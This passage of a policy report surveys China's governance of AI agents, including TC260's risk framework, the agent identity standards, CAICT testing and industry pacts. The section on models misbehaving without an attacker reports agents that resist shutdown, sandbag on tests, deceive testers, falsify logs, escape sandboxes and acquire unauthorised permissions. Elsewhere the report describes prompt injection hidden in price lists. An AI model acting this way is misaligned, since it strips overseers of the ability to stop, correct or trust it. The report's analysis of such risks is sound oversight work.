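| Reasoning and planning | Misread intentions, departures from the intended path, hijacked goals | The agent takes "never run out of toner" to mean ordering every day |
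| Tool use | Hijacked or poisoned tools, corrupted replies from tools, overload | A tampered price tool shows 400 yuan for a 4,000 yuan cartridge |
| Memory | Improper retention, distortion, contamination, theft | A false bank account number in memory redirects every later payment |

A single attack can involve several classes. For example, a hidden instruction in a price list changes the agent's goal, the agent saves a false account number, and an overly broad permission allows the payment. The owner could stop the attack at any of these three points, and the permission is the easiest to check.

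Three of the classes correspond closely to planning, action and memory in the research report. Identity and permissions have replaced perception as a heading. TC260 still covers misleading input, but under inherent risks, as a weakness of models in general. The change suits a document for people who run agents, because a company can revoke a permission much more easily than change how a model processes text.

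TC260 gives three causes for failures of reasoning and planning: limits in an agent's design, changes in its surroundings, and malicious interference. Its security guidance therefore covers failures that involve no attacker. The daily toner orders, for example, would be a plain misunderstanding, which many English-speaking engineers would call a safety problem rather than a security one.

Other risks that matter for agents appear outside the document's page on agents. Flaws in plug-ins and service interfaces are listed under computing infrastructure, and tampering with an agent's memory also appears under data. None of the four classes covers what several agents might do together, but TC260 opened a consultation in July on a draft guide to interaction between agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation on Network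 Security Standard Practice* (2026).

### Models that misbehave without an attacker

Among the inherent risks, TC260 warns that, to complete a task, a model may break rules, acquire permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive the people testing it, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. This risk fits the security view less easily because it arises without anyone misleading the model or stealing its credentials.

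One box in the guidance gives examples from industry reports. Some models kept working after a user told them to shut down. Some deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result. In other cases a model escaped its isolated test environment and broke into real outside systems to improve its score. A second box covers cyberattacks that agents carry out on their own. In research and testing, advanced models have repeatedly completed simulated multi-step attacks, bypassed the limits of the test environment and connected to outside networks. TC260 thinks an agent with a legitimate task could start such an attack on its own and, in serious cases, cause a large security incident without warning.

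The boxes don't include the names of models, companies or studies, so a reader can't check how common the behaviour was or how artificial the tests were. Published Chinese research gives some idea. AI Safety in China reports that a team from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile tested ten leading models as agents in dilemmas where only a harmful act would complete the task. Eight of the ten misbehaved in more than 65 percent of cases. Agents falsified logs and hid errors when they appeared to face a shutdown, and bent rules in favour of the party they served. Greater reasoning ability made the misconduct more direct and did not reduce it.

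These rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers built situations in which an agent could not complete the task without breaking the rules. But such situations do occur in business. If the only supplier with toner in stock charges 5,500 yuan, the purchasing agent can complete the task only by getting around its limit, perhaps by splitting the order and recording both halves in the accounts as routine purchases.

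A spending cap enforced by the payment service works whether the agent has been hijacked or has found a shortcut, which is a good argument for TC260's habit of putting limits outside the model. But if a model behaves better when it detects a test, a clean assessment is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. According to AI Safety in China, a team at Fudan University found that weaker agents did harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguised improper actions as legitimate behaviour, which makes this problem worse. TC260 acknowledges part of the problem, writing that unexpected behaviour poses new challenges to people's ability to control and interrupt AI, and to the effectiveness of safety tests.

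The last of the Framework's five governing principles also covers loss of control, along with trustworthy use. It names out-of-control agent behaviour as a prominent risk and calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI always remains under human control. In the preface, TC260 sees signs that AI is beginning to speed up its own improvement, and it urges vigilance about whether the technology's pace and direction will go beyond human foresight and control.

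The principle sets a goal and names the parts of a system for reaching it, but it does not specify what a monitor should look for or who would have the authority to shut down an agent that many companies depend on. Owners looking for practical steps will find the ordinary advice on permissions more useful.

### What changed from versions 1.0 and 2.0

TC260 has published a new version every year since 2024. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, calls this moving "in small, quick steps" in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). In Wen's summary, version 1.0 dealt with flaws in AI and risks in its use, and version 2.0 added effects on jobs and ethics, along with basic principles for trustworthy AI. Version 3.0 gives agents and embodied AI (robots and other machines with a body) their own headings.

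The earlier versions were also relevant to agents. According to *AI Safety Governance Framework*, an overview by the consultancy Asia Growth Partners, version 1.0 already covered adversarial attacks, tampering, supply chains and real-world risks, all of which apply to the purchasing agent. But version 1.0 had no single place where an agent's owner could find these risks together with the problems of borrowed identity, planning and long-term memory.

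Wen thinks the new headings reflect a structural shift. People used to bring their real-world activities into cyberspace, and now agents' actions in cyberspace affect the physical world. This somewhat overstates the change, since ordinary software has moved money and run factories for decades. But agents choose their own steps rather than following ones that people fixed in advance.

The most visible addition for agents is Appendix 2, the "Agentic AI risk management framework". It takes up nine pages in the Chinese text, more than the appendices on grading risks and on trustworthy AI combined. Embodied AI also has its own class of risks but no appendix.

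Appendix 1 sets out principles for grading risks, and the body of the Framework names three dimensions: where people use a system, how intelligent it is, and how widely they use it. The explicit mention of scale usefully adds to the Opinions' tiers. A purchasing agent in one company would rank low on scale. If its developer sold the same agent to 100,000 companies, one flaw in how it handles price lists could cost all of them money on the same day, even though each order stayed below 5,000 yuan.

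The Framework is voluntary, but Wen expects regulators to use it as a benchmark, and expects companies that follow it to gain their customers' trust. Both depend on being able to check whether a company has followed it. In CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes a system in which companies assess themselves, outside bodies verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks. Wang Zhiwei, an official at CAC's data and technology support centre, says in the same report that China still lacks regular professional testing of training data for contamination, of open-source components for backdoors (hidden ways in), and of the strength of safety guardrails. A company would especially want to rule out such backdoors before installing an agent like OpenClaw.

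## Identity and interconnection standards for agents

TC260's advice helps the purchasing agent's owner control its own software, but another company runs the supplier's agent. When a message arrives offering toner at 380 yuan a cartridge, the purchasing agent has to check whether the real supplier sent it. Both sides also need a common format for prices, orders and confirmations. In June 2026, SAMR and SAC issued a seven-part series to address both needs, *Artificial intelligence – Agent interconnection* (GB/Z 185-2026). The standards institute CESI led the drafting.

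### Why the standards bodies want one system

According to SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*, Zhu Meina, a deputy director-general at SAC, said the series targets weak identity management and traceability, high innovation costs, and agents that cannot work outside their maker's system.

The cost argument for a shared standard rests mostly on how many connectors companies would otherwise have to build. If 20 makers of purchasing agents want to reach 30 makers of sales agents, and every pair needs its own connector, they have to build 600 connectors. With a shared standard, each maker adapts its product once, for a total of 50 adaptations.

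Any widely used protocol, even a foreign one, would bring the same savings, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), both Western, already existed. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) argues that such protocols have produced no consensus and do not fully meet the industry's needs. The ministry doesn't list the unmet needs, but it calls trusted identity the cornerstone of the series, and the Chinese and Western designs differ most on identity.

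Regulators also need agents to have identities, because they can recall a faulty agent only if they can find the copies in use. Identity matters for liability, since a company that is harmed has to know whose agent it dealt with. But a verified identity is a limited basis for trust, because a genuine supplier can still overcharge or unknowingly send a price list that an attacker has altered.

Work on these standards began before the government had a policy on agents. According to 马's *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* (2026), CESI and more than 80 organisations launched a joint initiative on agent protocols at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, and 27 organisations became the first pilot users that December. The article's headline refers to eight documents, but SAC lists seven. The May 2026 Opinions then called for wider use of agent interconnection protocol (AIP) standards. The part on identity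 codes is dated 22 May, two weeks after the Opinions, according to PlusStd's catalogue entry *GB/Z 185.2-2026* (2026).

Huawei, Tsinghua University and the business software company Inspur helped write the series and were among the pilot users. Inspur says it has verified in real business settings that the standards work, but it has an interest in saying so, and 马 reports no test results.

### What the seven parts specify

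| Part | Title | What it specifies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | General architecture | The overall structure and the roles within it |
| 2 | Identity code | The format of an agent's code, and how providers assign and manage codes |
| 3 | Identity management | Registration, accounts, credentials and authentication |
| 4 | Agent description | How to describe an agent's abilities, and how to register, publish and update the description |
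| 5 | Agent discovery | The process for finding a suitable agent |
| 6 | Agent interaction | Exchanges between two agents, within a group, or in a mix of both |
| 7 | Agent tool invocation | The architecture, steps and data formats for calling outside tools |

Part 1 divides the system into five "domains". In the toner example, the employee who wants toner is in the user domain, and the two agents are in the agent domain. The organisation that issues identities is in the management service domain. The interconnection service domain consists of a directory of agents and a service that can route their messages. The payment service is in the resource access domain.

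Two of the five domains therefore consist of intermediaries between the companies. The operators of these intermediaries can keep impostors out, but they may also learn a lot about which companies do business with each other.

### From registration to payment

**Registration.** The purchasing agent's owner applies to an identity registration service provider. Once the agent passes verification, the provider opens an account, assigns the agent a unique code, and issues credentials. Anyone can copy the code, as they could a company's registration number, so the credentials are needed to prove that the agent is its rightful holder.

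**Description and discovery.** The supplier has registered its agent and published a description of what the agent can do, such as quoting prices for office supplies and accepting orders. The purchasing agent searches the directory for an agent that sells toner and finds the supplier's agent. An agent with an old contact saved in memory could skip the search, but it would miss any new suppliers.

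**Authentication.** Before exchanging anything else, the two agents must check each other's identity. In a common method, the supplier's agent sends a random number, the purchasing agent signs it with its secret key, and the supplier's agent checks the signature against the public record. They then swap roles. An impostor who has copied the code but lacks the key fails this check.

**Exchanging the task.** The purchasing agent asks for ten cartridges, and the supplier's agent quotes 3,800 yuan with delivery on Thursday. This is a peer-to-peer exchange. The purchasing agent could use one of the group modes in Part 6 to ask five suppliers for bids at once.

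The purchasing agent accepts and makes a tool call asking the payment service to transfer 3,800 yuan. Under the series, access to tools also depends on identity credentials and the result of authentication, so the service can refuse an unknown agent. But authentication doesn't establish how much the agent may spend, so the owner still has to set the 5,000 yuan limit at the payment service.

A provider can later update, suspend, reactivate or revoke the identity. If someone stole the purchasing agent's key, the owner could ask for a suspension, and agents that check whether an identity is still valid would then refuse to deal with the thief. But if a prompt injection took over the real agent, the agent would still pass every identity check until somebody noticed the strange orders.

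### What a registration platform would reveal

The registration platforms in the May 2026 Opinions are part of a wider plan for an "intelligent internet". According to Geopolitechs' translation, these platforms would manage digital identities, let agents declare their abilities, and offer search. They would also support queries about an agent's developer, deployment, interface protocols and compliance certificates.

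A supplier could use such a platform to check whether an established developer made the purchasing agent and whether the agent has passed a test. A regulator that learned of a flaw in one developer's product could look up that developer's other agents and warn their owners. But the Opinions do not distinguish what the public may see from what only an authority may. Their list of searchable items also omits the agent's owner, spending limit and past transactions, so a supplier would have to get those facts elsewhere.

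The Opinions also favour Internet Protocol version 6 (IPv6) for direct communication between agents. Unlike the older system of internet addresses, IPv6 has enough addresses to give every agent its own. Science and Technology Daily reports that Wang Xiaoyun, China Mobile's chief engineer, expects the number of connected things to grow from the hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions or even trillions. Few agents have identity codes so far. Organisers issued just over 2,000 to agents in key industries at a first ceremony in Beijing in July, according to 央视新闻.

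China also has several identity systems. CAICT runs one, a network with centres in Beijing and Xiamen. In October it invited developers, telecoms operators, universities and others to connect, the Securities Times reported. Li Bingqi, who heads internet research at one of CAICT's institutes, said people need to know who an agent is, whom it represents, what it may do and who is responsible. Li also said China needs to prepare the basic resources of a new internet early, to gain more influence over the rules. The Xiamen Daily, which quoted Li, described the service as an ID card, an address book and a web of trust.

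CNNIC, which manages China's .cn domain names, launched another platform, ATI, with Alibaba Cloud and others. ATI reuses the domain name system, which turns web names into network addresses, and the digital certificates that secure websites. IT168, a technology news site, reports that ATI also keeps a tamper-proof log of registrations. At the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen on 4 November, organisers announced a further platform for registering agents and looking up their identities across systems.

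An agent registered with one of these platforms may not be able to prove its identity on the others. Several registration providers could coexist, just as many companies sell domain names that work across the internet, but they would have to agree on a common format and accept one another's identity checks. Otherwise, the purchasing agent might need several identities to reach all its suppliers within China, which would bring back much of the burden the standards are supposed to remove.

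In May, CAICT launched a separate "trusted handshake protocol" for agents, along with an open-source community, according to GMT8 Press' *China Information and Communications Research Institute, together with the industry* (2026). China's government may want a single system, but Chinese institutes and companies are competing to build it.

### The Chinese protocol, MCP and Agent2Agent

The American AI company Anthropic published MCP in 2024. In 2025, Google published A2A, which lets agents describe themselves and pass tasks to each other. Both companies have since handed their protocols to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that hosts open-source projects.

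| | Chinese interconnection series (AIP) | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Identity, discovery, exchanges between agents and tool calls | Access to tools and data | Exchange of tasks between agents |
| Who maintains it | CESI led the drafting; SAMR and SAC issue it | A project under the Linux Foundation | A project under the Linux Foundation |
| How it handles identity | A registration provider checks the agent, then issues a unique code and credentials | Each tool service decides whom to admit, often with standard web authorisation | An agent publishes a "card" about itself, and its operator chooses among standard web login methods |

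The Chinese series and the two Western protocols, MCP and A2A, overlap heavily in function. Part 7 of the series serves roughly the same purpose as MCP, Part 6 roughly the same purpose as A2A, and the agent descriptions in Part 4 resemble A2A's agent cards. Parts 2 and 3 have no close equivalent in either Western protocol.

With A2A, the supplier could put its agent's card on its own website, and the purchasing agent would trust the card largely because the web address belongs to the supplier. The system is easy to join because anyone with a website can publish a card the same day without applying to a registry, but this also lets a fraudster publish one at a similar-looking address. A registration provider could catch that fraudster by asking for company documents and checking them carefully, and could withdraw an identity later, but every honest company would have to apply as well.

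MIIT's complaint about the Western protocols is therefore partly fair, because neither gives an agent a single identity that stays the same across systems. Their designers left identity to existing web security. But closing this gap doesn't require a new set of protocols. An A2A card could carry a Chinese identity code as an extra field, and CNNIC's platform already builds on the same web systems that A2A relies on.

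### Chinese proposals in international bodies

China is trying to make its approach international by getting it adopted in global standards bodies and by persuading other countries to use the Chinese documents directly, but the published results are modest.

SESEC considers it highly likely that China will refine its protocols at home before proposing them to ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, and to the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecoms. CAICT already has an ITU recommendation on agents, but international adoption of the interconnection series would be a much larger step because it would give foreign companies a reason to support Chinese-style identity codes.

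Six Huawei engineers submitted a proposal on agent identity in November 2025 to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. *Agent Identity Managenment* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how agents would register, how to structure and assign their identifiers, and how an "agent gateway" would manage their identities. No IETF working group had adopted the draft when it expired on 7 May 2026. Drafts lapse after six months unless someone renews them, so the engineers may have continued the work elsewhere, but this draft is not evidence that the IETF is moving towards the Chinese model.

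*Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Singla, 2026), an individual IETF draft by an independent author, proposes the opposite design, in which identities work without a central provider. It includes cryptographic "delegation chains", with which an agent could show who gave it authority. It shares its abbreviation with the Chinese AIP by coincidence, and would remove the intermediary on which the Chinese protocol depends. As an individual draft, it also carries no official weight, so the IETF has endorsed neither design.

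The Linux Foundation's agent group offers China a quicker way to take part in setting international standards. The group's work covers identity, authorisation and tool calls, and it plans to work with the IETF and the web standards body W3C to turn industry protocols into global standards, according to Geopolitechs. Membership gives Huawei, a gold member, and Lenovo a chance to influence the protocols that Western companies use, but does not commit them to dropping the Chinese ones.

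Chinese organisations are also promoting the series directly. CCTV reports that they presented an English translation at the 2026 World AI Conference, plan Russian and Arabic versions, and want to work with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and others to spread it. Participants at the conference also began drafting global guidelines on industrial robots and other embodied AI, which will cover cooperation among several agents, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Global guidelines on industrial embodied intelligence drafting begins* (2026). A complete, translated set of protocols could appeal to a country without its own, even if ISO never adopts it.

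Chinese and Western standards appear to be converging on message formats and tool calls but splitting on identity. Chinese companies take part in the Western projects, and MIIT plans a standard on the security of MCP, which suggests that the ministry expects Chinese developers to keep using the protocol. Software can also translate between formats fairly easily. For example, it could translate an order from the purchasing agent to a German supplier whose agent uses A2A.

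That software could not make a Chinese registry vouch for the German agent, or make the German company accept the registry's checks on the purchasing agent. Governments or registries would first have to recognise each other's checks, as countries do with passports. The initiative that participants launched in Wuzhen calls for open, non-discriminatory and transparent international standards for discovery, negotiation and execution, but doesn't settle who would vouch for which agents.

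### Objections to a central registry

A registry that helps a company identify a fraudster could also help a government watch ordinary users. This is only a slight concern for the company's purchasing agent, because the company is already on public business registers and its toner orders reveal little. But if a personal agent used the same permanent code to book a clinic, contact a lawyer and buy a train ticket, anyone who collected those records, including private companies and the police, could connect them.

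The standards don't make such tracking inevitable. An agent can check a signed credential without telling the registry about every encounter, much as a web browser checks a site's certificate. Agents can also communicate peer to peer, so a directory's operator need not see their messages. And a system could give a person's agent a different code for each service while still allowing a court to identify the owner after a fraud. But the Chinese design works against this last safeguard, because MIIT values a unique code for each agent as a way to trace it. How much privacy remains will depend on what registries record, how long they keep it and who may demand it.

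Operators can also revoke identities, and a provider that can disable a stolen identity can cut off a legitimate business, perhaps by mistake or on official orders. While few agents are in use, the purchasing agent's owner could go back to ordering by email. Once most suppliers accept orders only from registered agents, a wrongful suspension could stop the company from buying anything, so owners would need a fast way to appeal.

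SAC plans to make the identity code standards mandatory after trials, and SESEC warns that this would directly affect foreign companies' access to the Chinese market. A European developer might have to register its agents with a Chinese provider, disclose how it deploys them and support a second identity system. A large company could absorb that cost more easily than a start-up. Some developers might also have to register through a competitor, because Alibaba Cloud, which offers ATI through its website, also sells AI services.

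China's defenders can reply that every country sets conditions for products on its market, and that a published standard is easier to meet than a dominant platform's private rules. An English translation exists, and the Wuzhen initiative explicitly rejects discrimination. These points are reasonable, but they depend on whether foreign developers can, in practice, register for codes on the same terms and as quickly as Chinese developers, without disclosing more technical detail than the identity check requires.

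## CAICT's tests and the industry's pacts

The purchasing agent's owner can use an identity code to find out who made the agent, but someone has to test the agent to find out how often it orders the wrong toner. CAICT and many Chinese technology companies favour governing agents through tests, grades and shared commitments that the companies help to write.

### The case for tests and pledges

Part of the case is commercial. According to Science and Technology Daily, Chen Liang, a vice-president of the payments company Ant Group, argued at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November that the spread of agents depends less on whether they can finish a job than on whether people can trust them with it. If he is right, companies that sell agents have their own reason to want credible tests. They also know their products' weak points better than a regulator does, and can revise a test faster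 than a ministry can revise a rule.

ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* warns of a "crisis of review", in which agents produce work faster than the people responsible for it can check it, so those people either hold everything up or approve it unread. It proposes reviewing agents before they act, by defining safe behaviour and requiring evidence that the agent complies, much as civil engineers check a design against load limits. A manager who would soon stop reading 40 toner orders a day could instead study the results of one thorough test.

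### CAICT's standards and testbed

According to DigiChina, CAICT called for benchmarks with simulated environments in which agents could act in a June 2024 report. Agents had not yet become a policy priority. CAICT's standard for software engineering agents, written with partner companies, followed on 27 March 2025. It reportedly covers the technical and service abilities needed to develop such agents. Its full text does not appear to be public, so outside developers and customers may not know what it requires, unlike the companies that helped to write it.

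CAICT has since released standards for agents that test and maintain software. In March 2026 it began a series on assistant agents, according to *China Institute of Information and Communications Standards initiates the development of standards* (2026), a news item from GMT8 Press.

Its best-known international result is ITU-T F.748.46, a recommendation on requirements and evaluation methods for agents built on large models. The ITU approved it in the same week of March 2025, and Chinese state media credited CAICT with leading the work. DigiChina describes it as a guide to assessing how well agents perceive, plan, execute and interact, alone or in groups. ITU recommendations are voluntary, but a foreign buyer could still require this one in a tender.

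CAICT has also built a Trusted Agent Testbed, which supports four kinds of test. ITU names them without describing the tasks, but for the purchasing agent they might look like this:

| Test | What it could check |
|---|---|
| Protocol verification | Whether the agent formats an order as the shared protocol requires |
| Benchmark | How many purchases out of a fixed set it completes correctly, compared with other products |
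| Collaboration | Whether it can complete a purchase when the supplier's agent changes the price halfway through |
| Security | Whether it obeys an instruction hidden in a price list |

The collaboration test matters because two agents can each pass alone and still fail together. If the purchasing agent orders "10" for ten cartridges, the supplier's agent may process the order as ten boxes. In another of ITU's examples, a smart home agent switches off the refrigerator to save energy. A benchmark that measured only energy use would give that agent a high score, which is a known weakness of benchmarks.

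ITU reports no scores, pass marks or certificates from the testbed, and names no product that has gone through it. CAICT built the testbed to advance standardisation, lower testing costs and improve coordination, none of which requires publishing results. But the purchasing agent's owner can't use unpublished results to choose between two products. MIIT's AI standards committee, TC1, has also begun a project on general security requirements for agents, which could give security tests common criteria.

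### How a Shanghai draft grades agents

*Agent capability grading and evaluation method* (2026), a draft group standard from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Association, proposes a detailed method for grading agents on four levels.

| Level | What the agent can do | Task success rate |
|---|---|---|
| L1, basic | Follows single instructions or a preset workflow under full human control | Below 70% |
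| L2, assistive | Completes routine tasks within a fixed process and set of tools | At least 85% |
| L3, autonomous | Breaks down a vague request, plans, changes the plan when blocked, and delivers the result | At least 95% |
| L4, collaborative | Sets task goals, coordinates other agents or people, and improves itself | At least 99% |

The purchasing agent probably belongs at L3 if it can find another supplier when the usual one has no stock, and at L2 if it only follows a fixed procedure. An L3 agent must also be able to combine at least five tools.

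Testers begin by listing everything the target level requires in five areas: perception and understanding, decision and execution, task delivery, collaboration and evolution, and safety and alignment. For each requirement they should write at least ten test items, each with an input, a reference answer and a range of points. They run the agent on every item, preferably in a simulated environment, and calculate

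score = 100 × (points earned ÷ maximum points).

The testers set a pass mark of at least 80 beforehand, and the agent reaches the level if its score exceeds that mark. If they have no target level, they start at L1 and move up until the agent fails.

An agent can pass on its total score despite a serious weakness. Suppose the purchasing agent faces 200 items worth five points each, and 30 of them test security. If it scores zero on security and full marks on everything else, it earns 850 of 1,000 points and passes with 85. The draft partly protects against this by requiring testers to deduct points for harmful acts such as leaking private data, letting them make an unlawful act an automatic fail, and advising them to raise the pass mark for agents with high safety needs. How well this works depends on which acts testers list and how high they set the pass mark.

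The draft also doesn't explain how a 95 percent success rate fits with a pass mark of 80, since the total score decides the grade. Even at a 95 percent success rate, about one in 20 orders goes wrong. The levels measure ability and independence, so an L4 agent isn't necessarily safer than an L2 agent. It may well need closer supervision because it chooses its own goals.

The developer may run the test alone or jointly with others, or hire an outside body. The draft calls for blind testing, cross-checks by several experts, and comparisons with competing agents and human workers. People score every item in high-risk uses. In ordinary uses, software can do the scoring, and people recheck at least 10 percent of the routine items. Testers may adjust the pass mark and the weights to suit the business, so two agents with an L3 grade may have passed quite different tests. To compare them, a buyer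 would need the full reports, each of which should state the pass mark and the reasons for it.

### The pacts on personal data and payments

Companies that sign a pact promise to behave in a certain way, but unlike with a test, they don't have to prove anything first. The Internet Society of China released a pact on personal information in agents on 13 July 2026. Its first 31 signatories included Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance's cloud business Volcengine, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026).

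Signatories are to control risks at every stage of handling data, including collection, storage and processing. Officials from MIIT and SAMR attended the launch, and CAICT's chief engineer, Wei Ran, explained the pact's main points, according to 雷峰网's *《智能体个人信息保护自律公约》发布 31家企业共促AI生态规范* (2026). The report mentions no inspector or penalty. If a signatory's agent leaked personal data, the Personal Information Protection Law would give the authorities a much firmer basis for action than the pact.

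On 24 August the Payment and Clearing Association of China issued a pact on payments by agents, which TMTPost summarised. Members must set up a way to receive complaints, and give consumers an easy way to look up information and switch agent payments off. They may not use exclusive deals, forced bundling or cut-price subsidies to restrict users' choice. These duties are more specific than those reported from the July pact, and a customer can see whether a company has met them, for example by checking whether it offers an off switch. But the pact is written for consumers, so the purchasing agent's owner, as a business customer, may not get the same protection.

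### The Wuzhen convention

The broadest pact is the Self-Discipline Convention on AI Agent Development, which 20 organisations launched at Wuzhen on 4 November. A national federation of internet organisations arranged the drafting, which CAICT and the companies led. The companies include phone makers (Huawei, Honor, OPPO and Xiaomi), large platforms (Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and Douyin) and security firms (Qi An Xin, Sangfor and 360), according to 快科技's *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (2026), which relays CAICT's announcement. The founders listed in the article include no consumer group.

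Science and Technology Daily's report on the convention and 每日经济新闻's *华为、阿里等20家单位：共同抵制利用智能体实施算法压榨、黑灰产等行为* (2026) give much of the wording of the eight commitments.

| Commitment | What the founders promise |
|---|---|
| Trust | To build a system of trust among agents, including identities that others can verify |
| Infrastructure | To develop shared means of registering, finding and connecting agents |
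| Interoperability | To open interfaces and let agents delegate tasks, through negotiation between equals |
| Security | To assess risks in advance, monitor agents, cut them off when they behave abnormally, and share information on risks |
| Governance | To build rules into agents, test compliance, and oppose exploitative algorithms and illicit trades |
| Users' rights | To protect the rights to know, to choose and to keep final control, with attention to children and older people |
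| Industrial use | To make agents cheaper and easier to deploy, and fit them into existing production systems |
| Shared access | To open-source basic technology and make it easier to use in other countries |

About half of the convention promotes the industry, since infrastructure, interoperability, industrial use and shared access would all enlarge the market for agents. Some of it also describes work still to come. Ao Li, a vice-president of CAICT, told Science and Technology Daily that connecting agents across companies and platforms was still in technical trials.

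The wording on safety is often soft. For example, the founders will "strive" to ensure that models, plug-ins and skills come from reliable sources. If the purchasing agent's developer shipped a plug-in with hidden code, the developer could say it had tried. The commitment on users' rights is firmer. According to CCTV Finance, it explicitly requires companies to guarantee the user's final control. A company whose agent kept paying after the user pressed stop would clearly violate it.

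The founders have promised to be the first to carry out the convention, and to accept supervision by industry organisations and the public. 快科技 mentions no inspections, deadlines or penalties. The company-data firm Tianyancha states, in a text republished by DoNews, that the convention is not binding. A company that broke it would mainly risk its reputation, and perhaps a lower score if the voluntary credit ratings proposed in the May 2026 Opinions come into use.

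### Companies grading themselves

The obvious objection is that companies are setting the tests, taking them and grading the results. One founder, Shenyan Intelligence (深演智能), which sells an agent platform to large brands, has come close to boasting of this. Its chief technology officer told Jiemian News that becoming a founder had raised the company's safety practices from its own product standard to part of the industry's shared rules. A company whose product already fits the rules has little to change, while its rivals may have to redesign their products.

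CAICT's link to MIIT makes the arrangement less purely private. But CAICT also writes standards and runs tests, and it helped found the convention. If a product met its standard, passed its test and then caused harm, CAICT would have some reason to defend both the standard and the test.

Supporters can reply that voluntary texts in China often become the basis of later regulation, so it makes sense to start with rules that companies can carry out. In the clearest case so far, Huawei and other companies helped write the non-binding interconnection series, and five months later MIIT used it as the model for the identity codes in its licensing notice on phones and other devices. Huawei makes phones, so MIIT was applying a text that Huawei had helped draft to Huawei's own products and those of its competitors.

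A weaker case comes from Hong Kong, where the privacy regulator, 私隱專員公署 (2026), published a safety checklist for agents in August 2026. It prepared the checklist with reference to TC260's July guide, so a regulator in a separate legal system had used the guide within about a month. The case is weaker because the checklist is only advice and TC260 is a state committee rather than an industry body.

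Neither case involves a pact. The Wuzhen convention is only a month old, and the government influenced the companies rather than the reverse, since they were responding to its call for self-discipline in May. The Shanghai draft does list a 2024 document from AIIA, the AI industry alliance, among its references, but that shows one voluntary text drawing on another.

The identity code case partly supports the reply, but it also strengthens the objection. If an industry text may become a licence condition, it matters more who wrote it and whether anyone outside the industry tested it. Published scores and compulsory outside testing would help most, but neither the convention nor the Shanghai draft requires them.

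Tianyancha's text suggests a more modest way to check that the convention is working: see whether users know what they have authorised, whether key records are kept, and whether someone can locate a fault and stop the agent. The owner of the purchasing agent could try all three in an afternoon by reading its list of permissions, asking for last week's records and stopping it in the middle of an order.

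## What the platform companies do

The owner of a purchasing agent decides what the agent may do, but other companies decide whether it may enter their apps or use their payment services. In China, a few large groups hold much of this power. Tencent runs the messaging app WeChat and its payment service, Alibaba runs the shopping site Taobao, and Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group runs Alipay. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, makes the Doubao assistant. All of them also build AI products, so the company that sets the rules for an outside agent often competes with it.

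### Two ways into an app

ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE announced a Doubao assistant for phones on 1 December 2025, according to TechNode's *ByteDance denies reports of regulatory meeting over Doubao AI phone* (2025). The Nubia M153 was the first phone to include it. The assistant has system-level permissions, which go deeper than an ordinary app's, and can carry out a spoken request across several apps.

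It does this largely by analyzing screenshots. If an employee asks it to buy toner on Taobao, the assistant opens the app, takes a screenshot and uses a model to find the search box. It then simulates a tap, types "toner", takes another screenshot to read the results, and repeats the cycle until it reaches the checkout, without Taobao having to build anything to support it.

With an agreed interface, Taobao would instead publish a set of requests it accepts from outside software, such as a price query or an order. The agent would request the price of a particular cartridge and receive a number. Taobao would know which agent sent each request, and could answer price queries while refusing orders.

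| | Through the screen | Through an agreed interface |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent receives | An image it has to interpret | Data in a fixed format |
| Whose cooperation it needs | Technically, only the user's | The app developer's as well |
| What it can reach | Almost anything the user can open | Only the functions the developer offers |
| Typical problem | It misreads a page or taps the wrong button | The developer doesn't offer the function it needs |

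央视新闻 assesses the trade-off similarly. Screen control works almost everywhere but conflicts with the apps' security and business interests. Interfaces make rights and duties clear, but companies have to negotiate each one separately, so this method can't cover every app quickly. The two methods can also work together. The version of the assistant that ByteDance released in September 2026 uses both simulated taps and supported tools, according to *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus* (Ma, 2026).

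### The dispute over the Doubao phone

Within days of the first launch, WeChat was showing M153 users an error about an abnormal login environment and logging them out (Li, Lv and Zheng, *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent*, 2025). Users said that two large banking apps, including Agricultural Bank of China's, also blocked the assistant. Taobao and Alipay did too, according to Lawfare, an American site on law and security. Tencent denied specifically targeting the phone (Caixin Global, *ByteDance Riles Smartphone Ecosystem With AI Pitch*, 2025). A WeChat representative said the assistant might have triggered existing security controls.

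On 5 December, ByteDance restricted the assistant's use of financial apps, some uses in games, and the automatic collection of points and rewards, according to TMTPost's *AI Assistant “Doubao” to Tighten Rules on Automated Smartphone Operations* (2025). But in the same statement it called for protection of users' lawful right to use AI, China Daily (2025) reported. Some media then claimed that regulators had summoned ByteDance's executives over security and competition, but a source familiar with the matter told TechNode that this was untrue.

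The second phone, the Nubia NaviX Ultra, went on sale on 16 September 2026 for 5,999 yuan. 央视新闻 describes it as China's first agent phone to go through the full compliance process, from filing the model to getting network access. A ZTE executive attributed the two months between the phone's first showing and its release to this security and compliance work, according to 东方财富网's *150余款应用拒绝接入！豆包手机助手还能怎么玩？* (2026).

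ByteDance had also changed how its assistant treats other companies' apps. Its new Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP) lets developers refuse all automated operation, or refuse only screenshots, simulated input or changes to content, as 凤凰网科技's *豆包手机助手推出GUI合作协议 支持第三方应用自主选择* (2026) explains. They can set different permissions for different pages of an app. For the first 30 days, the assistant would operate only the phone's built-in apps, ByteDance's own apps, and outside apps whose developers had agreed.

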